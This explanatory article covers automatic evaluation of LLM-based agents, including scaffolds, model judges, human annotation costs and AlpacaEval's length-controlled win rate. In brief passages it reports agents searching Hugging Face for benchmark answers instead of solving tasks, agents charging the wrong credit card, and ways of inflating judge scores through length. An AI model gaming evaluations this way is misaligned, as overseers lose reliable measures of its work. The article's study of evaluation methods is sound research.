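# Automatic evaluation of LLM-based agents as an alternative to human-annotated benchmarks

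## What does it mean to evaluate an LLM-based agent automatically?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text in response to the text it receives. An LLM-based agent uses an LLM to choose actions, such as tool calls or clicks, over many steps to reach a goal. Businesses use agents to write software, handle customer requests and search the web. Evaluating an agent means giving it tasks and measuring how well it does them. Traditionally, people did much of this work by writing the tasks, supplying the correct answers and marking the results. Automatic evaluation uses programs, language models or other agents to do some or all of it.

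Definitions of "agent" vary. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes AI agents as systems that perceive their environment and act on it with some autonomy, using tools when needed. This definition covers more than LLM-based agents because it does not require a language model.

### The model, the scaffold and the run

A language model on its own only produces text. It cannot open a booking system, and it has no record of its earlier actions unless the text it receives includes one. The scaffold, which many papers call the "harness", is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

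*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes what the scaffold software does at each step. It assembles a prompt from the task description, standing instructions, a list of tools and the history so far. The model returns text, which the scaffold reads as a final answer, a tool request or something malformed. If the text is a tool request, the scaffold runs the tool, handles any error and adds the result to the history. Then the cycle starts again. The scaffold compresses the history when it grows long, and eventually ends the process.

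A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, together with the recorded actions and observations. Papers often call this a "trajectory". Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" for the attempt and "transcript" for the record.

Suppose a traveller has a ticket from Lisbon to Berlin on Tuesday and asks an airline's agent to move it to Wednesday. She has to land before 6 p.m., will pay at most €50 extra, and wants the charge on the card she used before. The agent looks up her reservation, searches Wednesday's flights, reads the fare rules, changes the reservation and charges the card. It then replies that she is booked on the 9.40 flight. The model wrote a request for each of those actions, and the scaffold carried it out.

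The model and the scaffold both affect the run, so a score describes the pair. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) of programming problems. The model solved 45.9% of the tasks with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the public leaderboard of SWE-bench, an older benchmark of the same kind. Scores typically spanned 15.6 percentage points when one model appeared with several scaffolds, and 12.0 points when one scaffold appeared with several models. Part of this variation is noise or undisclosed change, because repeat submissions of the same pair also differed, by a median of 5.4 points.

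The choice of scaffold depends on what the tester wants to know. The research organisation Epoch AI recommends using one standard scaffold to compare models, and leading commercial products to measure what the best systems can do. In *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) compare testing a model to testing an engine, and testing an agent to testing the whole car under various driving conditions.

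### Why a run is harder to judge than a reply

When a chatbot answers a question, everything relevant is in the text, although a judge may lack the knowledge to mark the answer. An agent's result often lies outside the text. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent may finish by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The user would see the same message even if the booking had failed.

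Agents also have side effects. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) collected 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, and used language models to search the logs of four of the benchmarks for behaviour that the scores did not reflect. Some agents had used the wrong credit card when booking flights. Others had looked for the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, instead of solving the task. Checking only the final result would miss both problems, because the flight or the answer could still be correct.

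A task can also have more than one valid solution. An 11.15 flight might suit the traveller as well as the 9.40, and the agent could sensibly read the fare rules before or after searching. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find good routes that the designers did not foresee. In one of its examples, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a test from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The solution was better for the customer than the expected one, but the benchmark marked it as a failure. Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2026) add in *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* that writing out the correct path by hand is often infeasible.

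The usual advice is therefore to grade what the agent produced, not the steps it took. This is sensible for the order in which an agent reads documents, but less so for its use of the credit card. An evaluator has to work out which steps matter to the person who made the request, and there is no general rule for doing so.

Tasks with many steps are also harder to evaluate because early mistakes carry forward. If the agent opens the wrong reservation at the start, every later step can be useless even if it is done correctly. Some tests miss this effect. The original Mind2Web, a benchmark for web agents, asks for the next action on stored copies of web pages, as Yehudai and colleagues describe. A wrong click there loses one mark and doesn't affect later steps, whereas on a live site it could ruin the rest of the task. Live environments capture these failures, but a single pass or fail at the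 end doesn't show where the run went wrong.

### Three jobs in every evaluation

An evaluation involves three jobs: writing the tasks, defining what counts as success, and judging each result. People, programs, language models and agents can each do at least part of any of these jobs. The options for the rebooking request might look like this:

| | Writing the task | Fixing what counts as success | Judging the result |
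|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | Airline staff write a request based on ones they have handled | Staff list the conditions that the new booking must meet | A reviewer reads the run and looks up the booking |
| **Program** | A script fills a template with invented passengers, dates and price limits | A script searches the timetable for every flight that meets the conditions | A script compares the booking and payment records with the accepted results |
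| **Language model** | A model writes the request in the voice of a hurried customer | A model turns the airline's policy into a list of criteria | A model reads the request, the criteria and the run, and returns a verdict |
| **Agent** | An agent tries out a draft request in a test copy of the booking system and drops it if no flight fits | An agent makes the change itself and saves the resulting records as a reference | An agent opens the booking system, inspects the reservation and the charge, and then returns a verdict |

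The judging column uses three terms. A programmatic check is a script that applies a fixed rule. A model judge is a language model that reads supplied material and returns a verdict, while an agent judge is an evaluator that first gathers evidence for itself. For example, a model judge given only the agent's closing message cannot discover that the reservation never changed, but an agent judge with access to the booking system can check the reservation directly.

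"Automatic" thus describes particular jobs within an evaluation, and few benchmarks automate all of them. People write and validate the questions in GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants, but each answer is scored by matching it against a short reference answer. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from problems that programmers reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. Human reviewers narrowed them down to 500, and software tests check whether an agent's fix works. AppWorld tests agents on everyday apps in a synthetic world of 100 fictitious users, and programs validate the tasks. Yehudai and colleagues, who describe all three benchmarks, find that good benchmarks rarely depend on human-written data alone.

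Some tests also use a language model to simulate the user. In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, a second model plays the customer whom the agent is trying to help. Epoch AI notes that the choice of this second model can noticeably change the score, even though it does not grade the agent.

The amount of human work an evaluation takes depends heavily on whether people write the tasks and checks or judge the results. People can write a task or check once and reuse it in every later run, but they have to judge each new result separately. At ten minutes each, judging Kapoor and colleagues' 21,730 runs by hand would take more than 3,600 hours.

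The jobs also depend on one another. If the script that lists acceptable flights omits the 11.15, the programmatic check will fail an agent that did just what the traveller wanted. The check applies its rule correctly, but the previous job gave it an incomplete list.

### Where the question came from

In *Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023), a group working with the AI lab of the Chinese technology company Tencent called the automatic evaluation of "LLM-based agent intelligence" critical to building better agents. They considered human-annotated datasets such as AlpacaEval, a test of chat replies, costly, slow, and hard to scale or adapt. They also worried about leakage, in which test material ends up in a model's training data. As an alternative, they proposed word-guessing games that models play, some of them against each other.

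AlpacaEval is a slightly odd example. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, list it among the early uses of model judges, so a machine had already taken over one of the three jobs from people. The complaint makes more sense when applied to fixed datasets in general, and that version is still current. Yehudai and colleagues also describe static, human-annotated data as expensive to make and quickly outdated. They suggest synthetic tasks and model or agent judges as possible remedies, provided that quality does not suffer.

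In the 2023 work, "intelligence" meant performance on chosen tasks, measured by ratings of how well a model described a word, either plainly or evasively, and by results such as the share of games it won. A high score is evidence of skill at those games. Any broader claim about intelligence needs separate support.

### Reliability and validity

Whether an automatic evaluator can replace a human one depends on its reliability and validity. A reliable evaluator gives the same verdict when it judges the same thing again, and a valid one gives the right verdict. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) takes this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, where random errors reduce reliability and systematic errors reduce validity.

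A model judge is unreliable if it passes the rebooking run in the morning and fails the identical run in the afternoon. The script that omits the 11.15 flight is consistent, but its verdict is wrong for any agent that picked that flight. Norman and colleagues point out that a model judge comparing two answers would get a perfect score for repeatability if it always preferred the answer in position A, even though it would be as biased as a judge can be. Two of the models they tested showed a milder form of this, with highly repeatable verdicts and a marked preference for one position.

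Averaging many verdicts from the same judge therefore reduces random errors but not systematic ones. Reliability is also much easier to test than validity, because it only requires running the evaluator again. Testing validity requires an independent way of knowing the right verdict, either from a careful human reviewer or from a fact such as the state of the booking database.

"Reliability" has a second meaning in this field. Mohammadi and colleagues use it for the agent's own behaviour, including whether the agent succeeds consistently when it repeats a task. An agent with a 75% chance of success on each independent attempt has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). A reliable evaluator would report this inconsistency accurately.

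The reliability of a whole leaderboard depends on what the reader wants to conclude from it. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks with a coefficient that runs from 0 to 1. It measures the variation from lasting differences between the things being ranked, as a share of that variation plus the noise that could reorder them. The advantage a model gets from a well-matched scaffold counts as a real difference when ranking complete agents, but as noise when ranking the models themselves. Across benchmarks, the coefficient ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete agents and from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised the coefficient for models by at most about 0.1, because the uncertainty came largely from having tried so few scaffolds.

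## Why is evaluation by people expensive, and how reliable is it?

Human evaluation of agents is expensive, mainly because the tasks need specialists to judge them and every new system needs new verdicts. Developers want to avoid this expense by using automatic evaluators, but they usually check those evaluators by comparing their verdicts with people's. Human judgment is not a fully reliable standard for this comparison, because people often disagree about the same piece of work.

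### Costs paid once and costs that recur

Writing tasks and success criteria is a one-time cost, but each new model or scaffold adds the cost of judging its runs and settling disagreements between judges.

Suppose the airline from the rebooking example wants a benchmark of 200 customer requests and tests each agent three times on every request. Two people judge each run separately, and a third settles the one run in ten on which they disagree. With invented but plausible times, the work looks like this:

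| Job | Assumption | Hours | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the requests | 200 requests, 1.5 hours each | 300 | Once |
| Listing the conditions for success | 200 requests, 1 hour each | 200 | Once |
| Checking the requests and conditions | 200 requests, 30 minutes each | 100 | Once |
| Judging the runs | 600 runs, two people, 10 minutes each | 200 | For every system |
| Settling disagreements | 60 runs, one more person, 10 minutes each | 10 | For every system |

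At $50 an hour, the airline pays $30,000 to build the benchmark and $10,500 for judging each time it tests a system. By the third system, it has spent more on judging than on building. If it tests a new version every month for two years, judging costs $252,000. Automating the judging would save money on every test, while automating the task writing would save money only when the airline builds the benchmark or has to replace tasks that are no longer useful.

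### Crowdworkers and chat replies

Early work on model judges dealt with short chat replies, which people can compare without special training. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used simulated human feedback to make chat models cheaper to develop, and collected real feedback for comparison. Workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, read an instruction with two replies and chose the better one. Of 34 applicants, the researchers kept the 16 who agreed with them more than 70% of the time on a 25-question test.

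The workers earned a median of $21 an hour. Collecting preferences on 10,000 instructions for training was a one-time cost of $3,000. Evaluating a single model on 805 instructions cost $242, and each further model would have cost another $242.

The paper's best-known claim is that simulated feedback was 45 times cheaper than crowdworkers. That figure compares the cost of a whole experiment, $3,150 with people and $70 with language models. Most of the $70 would have gone on training labels, which cost only $6 per 1,000 because Dubois and colleagues replaced half of them with coin flips to imitate human inconsistency and paid a model for only the other half. Evaluation labels had no coin flips added and cost $12 per 1,000, against $300 for people, so the saving for evaluation alone was 25-fold. Neither ratio includes the human labels needed to check the simulated ones.

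*AlpacaEval*, which grew out of this project, comes with about 20,000 human preferences between a model's reply and a reference reply. They include about 650 examples that four people each labelled. To measure human agreement, the project takes one person's label, compares it with the majority of the other three, and repeats this for each of the four. It scores model judges against the human majority in the same way. Its own table gives these figures, with prices and times per 1,000 comparisons:

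| Annotator | Agreement with the human majority | Price | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 65.7% | $300 | 36,800 seconds (about 10 hours) |
| GPT-4 with AlpacaEval's prompt | 69.2% | $13.60 | 1,455 seconds (about 24 minutes) |
| Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta | 67.5% | $0.40 | 209 seconds |
| A rule that always picks the longer reply | 62.2% | $0 | 0 seconds |

A crowdworker matched the majority about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for a coin toss. GPT-4's verdicts varied less from one attempt to the next, which makes it easier to match a majority, so its higher figure doesn't make it a better judge than a person. The last row is more worrying, because a rule that ignores the content of the replies came within 3.5 points of a human annotator. AlpacaEval's developers found that their crowdworkers often favoured length and lists over factual accuracy. They suspect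 that this reflects how they collected the labels more than what people want.

### Specialists and agent tasks

The crowdworkers needed about 37 seconds per comparison. Judging an agent's work can take far longer, and the judge may need to know accounting or software engineering. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on work from 44 occupations, using tasks written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each of the 1,320 tasks went through about five human reviews, which don't have to be repeated for each new model. For the 220 published tasks, three specialists compared each of a model's three attempts with other work on the same task. That makes nine comparisons per task, at more than an hour each, or about 2,000 hours of expert time for every model tested.

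*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) evaluates agents more cheaply, on freelance projects in fields such as architecture and game design. Three evaluators decide whether a client would accept the agent's work on each project. They take 11.4 minutes each on average, or about 131 hours per agent for the 230 projects in the private test set. Judging is this quick because evaluators give a single overall verdict, with a suggested limit of 20 minutes. The team also saved money on writing tasks by buying past work from freelancers for an average of $41 per project, although the projects in the final set had originally cost $633 on average.

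One-off jobs can be just as demanding. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) reports that software maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task in the programming benchmark FrontierCode. Rubrics, or lists of criteria for marking an answer, also need experts. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations. Reference answers for ordinary office work are cheaper. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) estimates that a person needs about three hours to produce each reference document, so a single human attempt at 110 tasks would cost $4,950 at $15 an hour.

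Even a yes-or-no label is expensive when the annotator has to read a long run first. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked people whether research reports and coding runs met particular criteria. The coding runs had up to 180 turns, and the annotators had to understand Python, Linux and tool calls. Producing 2,458 final labels took about 500 hours, worth roughly $24,500 at a US rate for skilled technical annotators. Each label therefore took about 12 minutes, worth about $10, including two independent readings and a further check where they differed.

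Checking can also take much more time than planners expect. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) used 850 commissioned recordings of people doing computer tasks, 166 hours in total, to test whether automatic judges could tell success from failure. The vendor estimated that the work would take 1,960 hours but reported 6,077.5. Designing and recording the tasks took 3,400 hours, and the other 2,677.5 went on several rounds of review, some of which the team added only after finding that its reviewers needed more calibration.

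Model judges cost far less per verdict than people do. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, a model judge cost about 27 cents per report. The team still needed people to check how well the judges did, but only on 12 of the 2,304 reports. Ten PhD-level annotators labelled 3,695 pairs, each consisting of one report and one criterion. Two annotators labelled each pair, and a third settled disagreements.

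### How often people agree

Experts don't necessarily agree with each other more than crowdworkers do. Specialists in GDPval, for instance, agreed 71% of the time. Agreement also depends heavily on the question. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether an agent's work was acceptable, but only 56.9% of the time when they compared the work of two agents and could also call it a tie. Guessing would have given 33% agreement on the comparison. Evaluators chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time.

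The 94.4% agreement rate is weak evidence that evaluators can agree on which pieces of work succeed, because they rejected nearly everything. The best agent in that study completed only 2.5% of the projects, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). Mazeika and colleagues audited every piece of work that evaluators had accepted, which is a better safeguard than measuring agreement. They expect agreement to fall as agents' output becomes more complex.

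Cohen's kappa corrects for this problem by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two groups of annotators in Peng and colleagues' study agreed on 90.4% of labels, and chance would have produced about 50%. Their kappa was therefore (0.904 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.81. This kappa is much stronger evidence of real agreement than the higher raw percentage from the freelance projects.

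### Why people disagree

Some disagreements come from mistakes. Peng and colleagues compared each group's labels with the final ones, averaging accuracy on criteria the agent had met with accuracy on criteria it had not. On coding runs, the hired annotators scored 94.8% and the researchers' internal group 86.2%. The true error rates could be higher, because the team rechecked only the labels on which the groups differed. If both groups made the same mistake, it would have stayed in the final labels.

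Tasks and rubrics contain mistakes too. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), 256 experienced consultants, bankers, lawyers and other professionals wrote and reviewed tasks based on their work. Experts who had not been involved attempted 96 of the tasks from scratch. Their attempts revealed a minor fault in the instructions, rubric or supporting information in 10% of those tasks. The check took around 130 hours, which helps explain why few benchmarks include one.

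Other disagreements arise because the criterion is unclear. Peng and colleagues discarded about 6% of the criteria they had gathered because nobody could apply them consistently, including one that required "the most up-to-date information" without giving a date. The problem was harder in AgentHorizon. Its annotators had designed the tasks and recorded themselves completing them, yet Lù and colleagues excluded 327 of the 850 recordings from their examples of success because they could not resolve reviewers' concerns.

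Ambiguity also affects how to interpret a model's disagreement with people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) examined text-labelling studies in which three people had labelled each text. Models agreed with one person much less often when the other two had disagreed about the text. Much of what looks like model error may therefore come from the text or the instructions, so counting every mismatch as model error would make the model look worse than it is.

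Tighter criteria reduce this kind of disagreement, but they can leave out what the client cares about, which makes the evaluation less valid even as it becomes more reliable. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for their freelance projects and found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, so they went back to overall verdicts.

Finally, competent people can want different things. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts had compared the same pairs of chat replies. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where both crowdworkers agreed with each other and both experts did too, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Random mistakes could explain some of these conflicts, but that is less likely when both people in each group made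 the same choice.

These differences largely cancelled out in the averages, and both groups ranked the six models in the dataset in the same order. The rankings may not agree on longer leaderboards, where models' scores are closer together. Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range of scores, changing the group of annotators would alter at least one position 86% of the time. The choice of annotators matters even more when a developer checks a model judge item by item, because the judge's verdict on an item could match the crowdworkers' label but not the experts'.

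### Leakage and ageing

A fixed test set can lose its value after people have paid for it. Its contents may leak into training data, which lets a model do well by remembering the answers. iMerit, a company that sells data annotation, describes a 2026 analysis in which OpenAI found such leakage on SWE-bench Verified, where leading models could reproduce details of the human-written fixes word for word. An agent can also look up answers during the test, as some did in the study by Kapoor and colleagues.

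Keeping the tasks private reduces both risks. The Remote Labor Index publishes only ten of its 240 projects, and it blocks certain websites because some of the human-made work exists online. But outsiders cannot check private tasks for faults like those found in APEX-Agents.

Test sets can also become less useful without leaking. On the original AlpacaEval leaderboard, GPT-4 beat the reference model in 95.3% of comparisons, which left little room to show that a later model was better. Harder replacement tasks need more specialised authors, so each new set tends to cost more than the last. Correct answers can also become outdated. If the airline changes its fare rules, some of its 200 lists of conditions become wrong, and correcting them adds to what looked like a one-off cost.

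Human preference data also becomes outdated. The labels behind AlpacaEval compare replies from 2023 models, so a judge's agreement with those labels does not establish that it would agree with people about the work of a current agent.

### Running the agent

Running the agent costs money even when judging is free. GAIA's answer matching costs almost nothing, but Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one pass through GAIA with a leading model can cost $2,829 before any savings from caching. The scaffold also affects the cost. In Exgentic, a comparison of agent configurations, the most expensive setup cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks.

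The same article puts the cost of Kapoor and colleagues' 21,730 runs at about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that rate, the airline's 600 runs would cost about $1,100 per system, roughly a tenth of what it pays its human judges. The most accurate agent judge in AgentHorizon cost about 40 cents per run. At that price, judging the airline's runs would cost $240, and running the agent would become the larger expense.

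## How does AlpacaEval use a model in place of a human judge?

A language model does the scoring in AlpacaEval, although "Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models" (2023) describes the benchmark as human-annotated. People supplied the instructions for models to answer. The developers used human preference labels only to check the judge, and those labels play no part in a new model's score. Once the software is installed, a team can test a model without anyone reading the replies.

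### From 805 instructions to a win rate

AlpacaEval contains 805 instructions from five existing collections. Most are about as simple as one that reads "How did US states get their names?" The model under test answers every instruction, and a reference model has already answered them all. For each instruction, the software puts both answers into a prompt and asks the judge, a version of GPT-4, which one is better.

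AlpacaEval randomises the order of the two replies because judges tend to favour the first one they read. This tendency can still decide individual verdicts, which adds noise, but it doesn't favour either model overall. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, found that a later judge, GPT-4o, gave inconsistent verdicts on 58.3% of AlpacaEval comparisons when they swapped the order. They suspect that many of these replies were too similar to separate, or that the judge was guessing.

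The win rate is the average of the verdicts. In the original version, a win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a pair of identical replies as 0.5. A model with 400 wins, 395 losses and 10 identical replies would score (400 + 5) / 805, or 50.3%. The reference model always scores 50% against itself.

Some variants of the judge also explain their choices. In an example from *AlpacaEval*, GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4 Turbo both answered the question about state names. The judge chose GPT-4 Turbo's reply for its detail, bold headings and wider range of examples, and called the other reply accurate but less comprehensive. The judge's explanation didn't mention that the two replies gave different meanings for the Choctaw origin of "Alabama", so a reply that wins may still be wrong.

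### What changed in version 2

The first version, from 2023, used GPT-4 as the judge and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as the reference. In January 2024 the developers gave both roles to gpt-4-1106-preview, a preview release of GPT-4 Turbo. The stronger reference made the benchmark harder, and the new judge cost about half as much to run. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a paper on training methods, describes using this model in both roles as standard practice.

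The developers also changed the form of the verdict in version 2. The original judge ranked the two replies, so each comparison was a full win or a full loss. The new judge outputs a single token (a word or part of a word) that identifies the better reply, and the software reads the probability the judge gave each option. If the judge gives the new model's reply a 70% probability, that comparison adds 0.7 to the total instead of 1. The developers were surprised that these changes also reduced the judge's bias towards long replies.

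Scores from the two versions are not comparable:

| | Version 1 | Version 2, before any length correction |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Reference | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Verdict | Win or loss | Probability of a win |
| GPT-4's win rate | 95.3% | 23.6% |
| Alpaca 7B's win rate | 26.5% | 2.6% |

GPT-4 and Alpaca 7B, a small model from Stanford, did not get worse between versions. They faced a much stronger opponent.

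The choice of reference can also change the order of the models. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, ranked 22 models on a similar benchmark, Arena-Hard, using each model in turn as the reference. They compared each ranking with one based on human votes, using Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when two rankings match. With one of their judges, tau ranged from 0.581 with the best reference to 0.324 with the worst.

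The worst reference was o3, the strongest model in the group. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about which of the other models was better. Very weak references caused the same problem in reverse, and AlpacaEval's instructions showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 Turbo topped AlpacaEval's own leaderboard in March 2024, so by this standard it was probably a poor choice of reference.

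A benchmark with an uninformative reference also needs more prompts. Suppose a judge favours one model over another on 55% of the prompts where the two models' results against the reference differ. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting this difference reliably takes 617 such prompts. With o3 as the reference, results differed on only 45% of prompts, so the test would need 1,372 in total, which is more than either Arena-Hard or AlpacaEval has.

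### Pairwise, single-score and rubric judging

AlpacaEval uses pairwise judging, in which the judge sees two replies and picks one. The judge only has to prefer one reply to the other, so it needs no fixed standard of quality. The drawback is that comparing every pair among 22 models on 750 prompts takes 173,250 verdicts. Comparing each model with one reference takes only 16,500, but this assumes that if model A beats the reference and the reference beats model B, then A would also beat B. Model judges' verdicts often fit this assumption, but not always.

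In single-score judging, the judge reads one reply and gives it a mark. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced an early example, MT-Bench, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and a model judge marks the answers from 1 to 10. A new model can be scored on its own, but good models tend to get very similar marks. In *AdaDPO* (2026), which compares training methods, the two main methods scored 8.03 and 8.01, a gap that the paper treats as too small to be meaningful. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind MT-Bench, reported that the benchmark could separate only 22.6% of model pairs with 95% confidence, compared with 83.2% for AlpacaEval 2.

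Rubric-based judging splits the decision into criteria. The criteria can be general, as in UltraFeedback, a dataset of replies for training models. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-4 marked each of those replies from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Criteria can also be specific to one task, like those physicians wrote for HealthBench. A rubric shows why a reply lost marks, but someone has to write it, and it can leave out something important, as Mazeika and colleagues found with their freelance projects.

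A judge can combine scoring with comparison. An early judge from the LMSYS team scored each of two replies from 1 to 10 and preferred the one with the higher score. In tests by AlpacaEval's developers, it chose the longer reply 74% of the time when the lengths clearly differed.

### Length bias

AlpacaEval's first judge had a weaker form of the same bias. It chose the longer reply 68% of the time when the two differed by more than 30 characters, compared with 64% for the crowdworkers. The developers originally did not correct for length because people and models seemed to share the preference.

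The leaderboard's popularity changed this, because a team could now raise its score by making its model wordier. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that adding one sentence to the prompt was enough. It compared GPT-4 Turbo's replies to the altered prompt with its ordinary replies. The altered replies won 64.3% of the comparisons when the sentence asked for as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when it asked for concise answers that still contained all the necessary information. Asking for detail also raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, above the 15.8% that a June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored with its normal prompt.

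### The length correction

Dubois and colleagues set out to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' replies had the same length. They did this with a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They fitted it to the judge's existing verdicts, so the correction needs no new ones:

P(judge prefers model *m*) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh((Lₘ − L_b) / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

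The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a probability. It maps zero to 50%, positive numbers to more than 50%, and negative numbers to less than 50%. The letter *b* stands for the reference (the "baseline") and *x* for the instruction.

The first term, θₘ − θ_b, is the model term, which represents how much better or worse the model is than the reference in general.

In the length term, Lₘ and L_b are the lengths of the two replies, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between them across instructions. The tanh function flattens large values, so an extra 500 characters make less difference when one reply is already much longer than the other. The regression estimates φ, the strength of the judge's preference for length, separately for each model.

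In the last term, γₓ measures how difficult instruction *x* is for the reference, and ψₘ − ψ_b sets how much that difficulty affects the comparison. For example, a reference that is weak at coding will lose more often on coding questions, regardless of reply length.

If the two replies have the same length, Lₘ − L_b is zero and so is the whole length term. The corrected win rate is the average of what remains:

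Length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over *x* of logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model is slightly worse than the reference, with a model term of −0.4, but it usually writes longer replies. The judge's preference for length, φ, is 0.8, and s is 500 characters. On three instructions, the model's reply is 600 characters longer than the reference's, 1,000 longer and 250 shorter:

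| Instruction | Model term | Length term | Instruction term | Probability of a win | Probability with length term at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.8 × tanh(1.2) = 0.67 | 0.30 | 63.8% | 47.5% |
| 2 | −0.40 | 0.8 × tanh(2.0) = 0.77 | −0.20 | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| 3 | −0.40 | 0.8 × tanh(−0.5) = −0.37 | 0.60 | 45.8% | 55.0% |
| Average | | | | 54.6% | 46.0% |

For the first instruction, the three terms add up to 0.57, which the logistic function turns into 63.8%. Without the length term, the other two add up to −0.10, which gives 47.5%. The model seemed to beat the reference overall, but it loses after the correction. Its score on the third instruction goes up because its reply there was shorter than the reference's.

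The developers estimate each instruction's difficulty once, using all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit the other terms for one model at a time, so a new entry doesn't change the existing scores. The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate. The reference model gets 50% against itself, and if model A scores 60% against model B, then B scores 40% against A.

### How well the correction works

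The correction made scores much less sensitive to the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate now varied from 41.9% to 51.6%, depending on whether the prompt asked for concise or detailed replies. Models with short replies moved up the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%, while Guanaco 13B, which writes longer replies, fell 12 places. Many of the largest falls were among open models trained on preference data, which fits the suspicion that some of them had benefited from the judge's bias toward long replies.

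Some length bias remained after the correction. Asking Claude 2.1 for more detail still raised its score from 25.3% to 30.3%, about level with the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer judges may need less correction, since a 2026 comparison of 21 of them found only a small length bias.

The method also treats extra length as if it had no value. A longer reply may win because it includes a step that the shorter one leaves out, and the regression cannot distinguish that step from padding. The method corrects only for length, though Dubois and colleagues point out that terms could be added for other biases, such as a preference for lists. Someone would first have to suspect each bias.

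The correction also created a new way to cheat. If a model's replies are short mainly where they are bad, the regression can attribute the losses to length and raise the model's score. When the researchers deliberately cut GPT-4 replies short, the replies scored 3.7% without the correction and 25.9% with it. Penalizing large values of φ lowered the corrected score to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected score.

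### Agreement with human voters

The main evidence for the correction comes from a comparison with Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by human votes. Users type a request, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Across 38 models, the correction raised the Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

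That is a small gain on a small sample, and the test for a difference gave a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold for statistical significance. The correlation also depends on which models are compared. A month later, LMSYS found a correlation of about 0.91 for the corrected scores among 20 top models. Models of similar quality, which developers most want to compare, are harder to rank.

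Chatbot Arena is an imperfect standard. Dubois and colleagues call it a "silver standard" because its voters may pay more attention to a reply's surface features than to its accuracy. A judge with the same weakness would agree very well with those voters.

A judge can rank models much as people do even if it often disagrees with them on individual comparisons. In the developers' original tests, GPT-4 often disagreed with the crowdworkers' majority, yet its ranking of nine models had a correlation of 0.97 with theirs. Many of its errors presumably cancelled out over the full set of instructions. A rule that always picks the longer reply did almost as well as GPT-4 on individual comparisons, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.27 with the crowdworkers' ranking.

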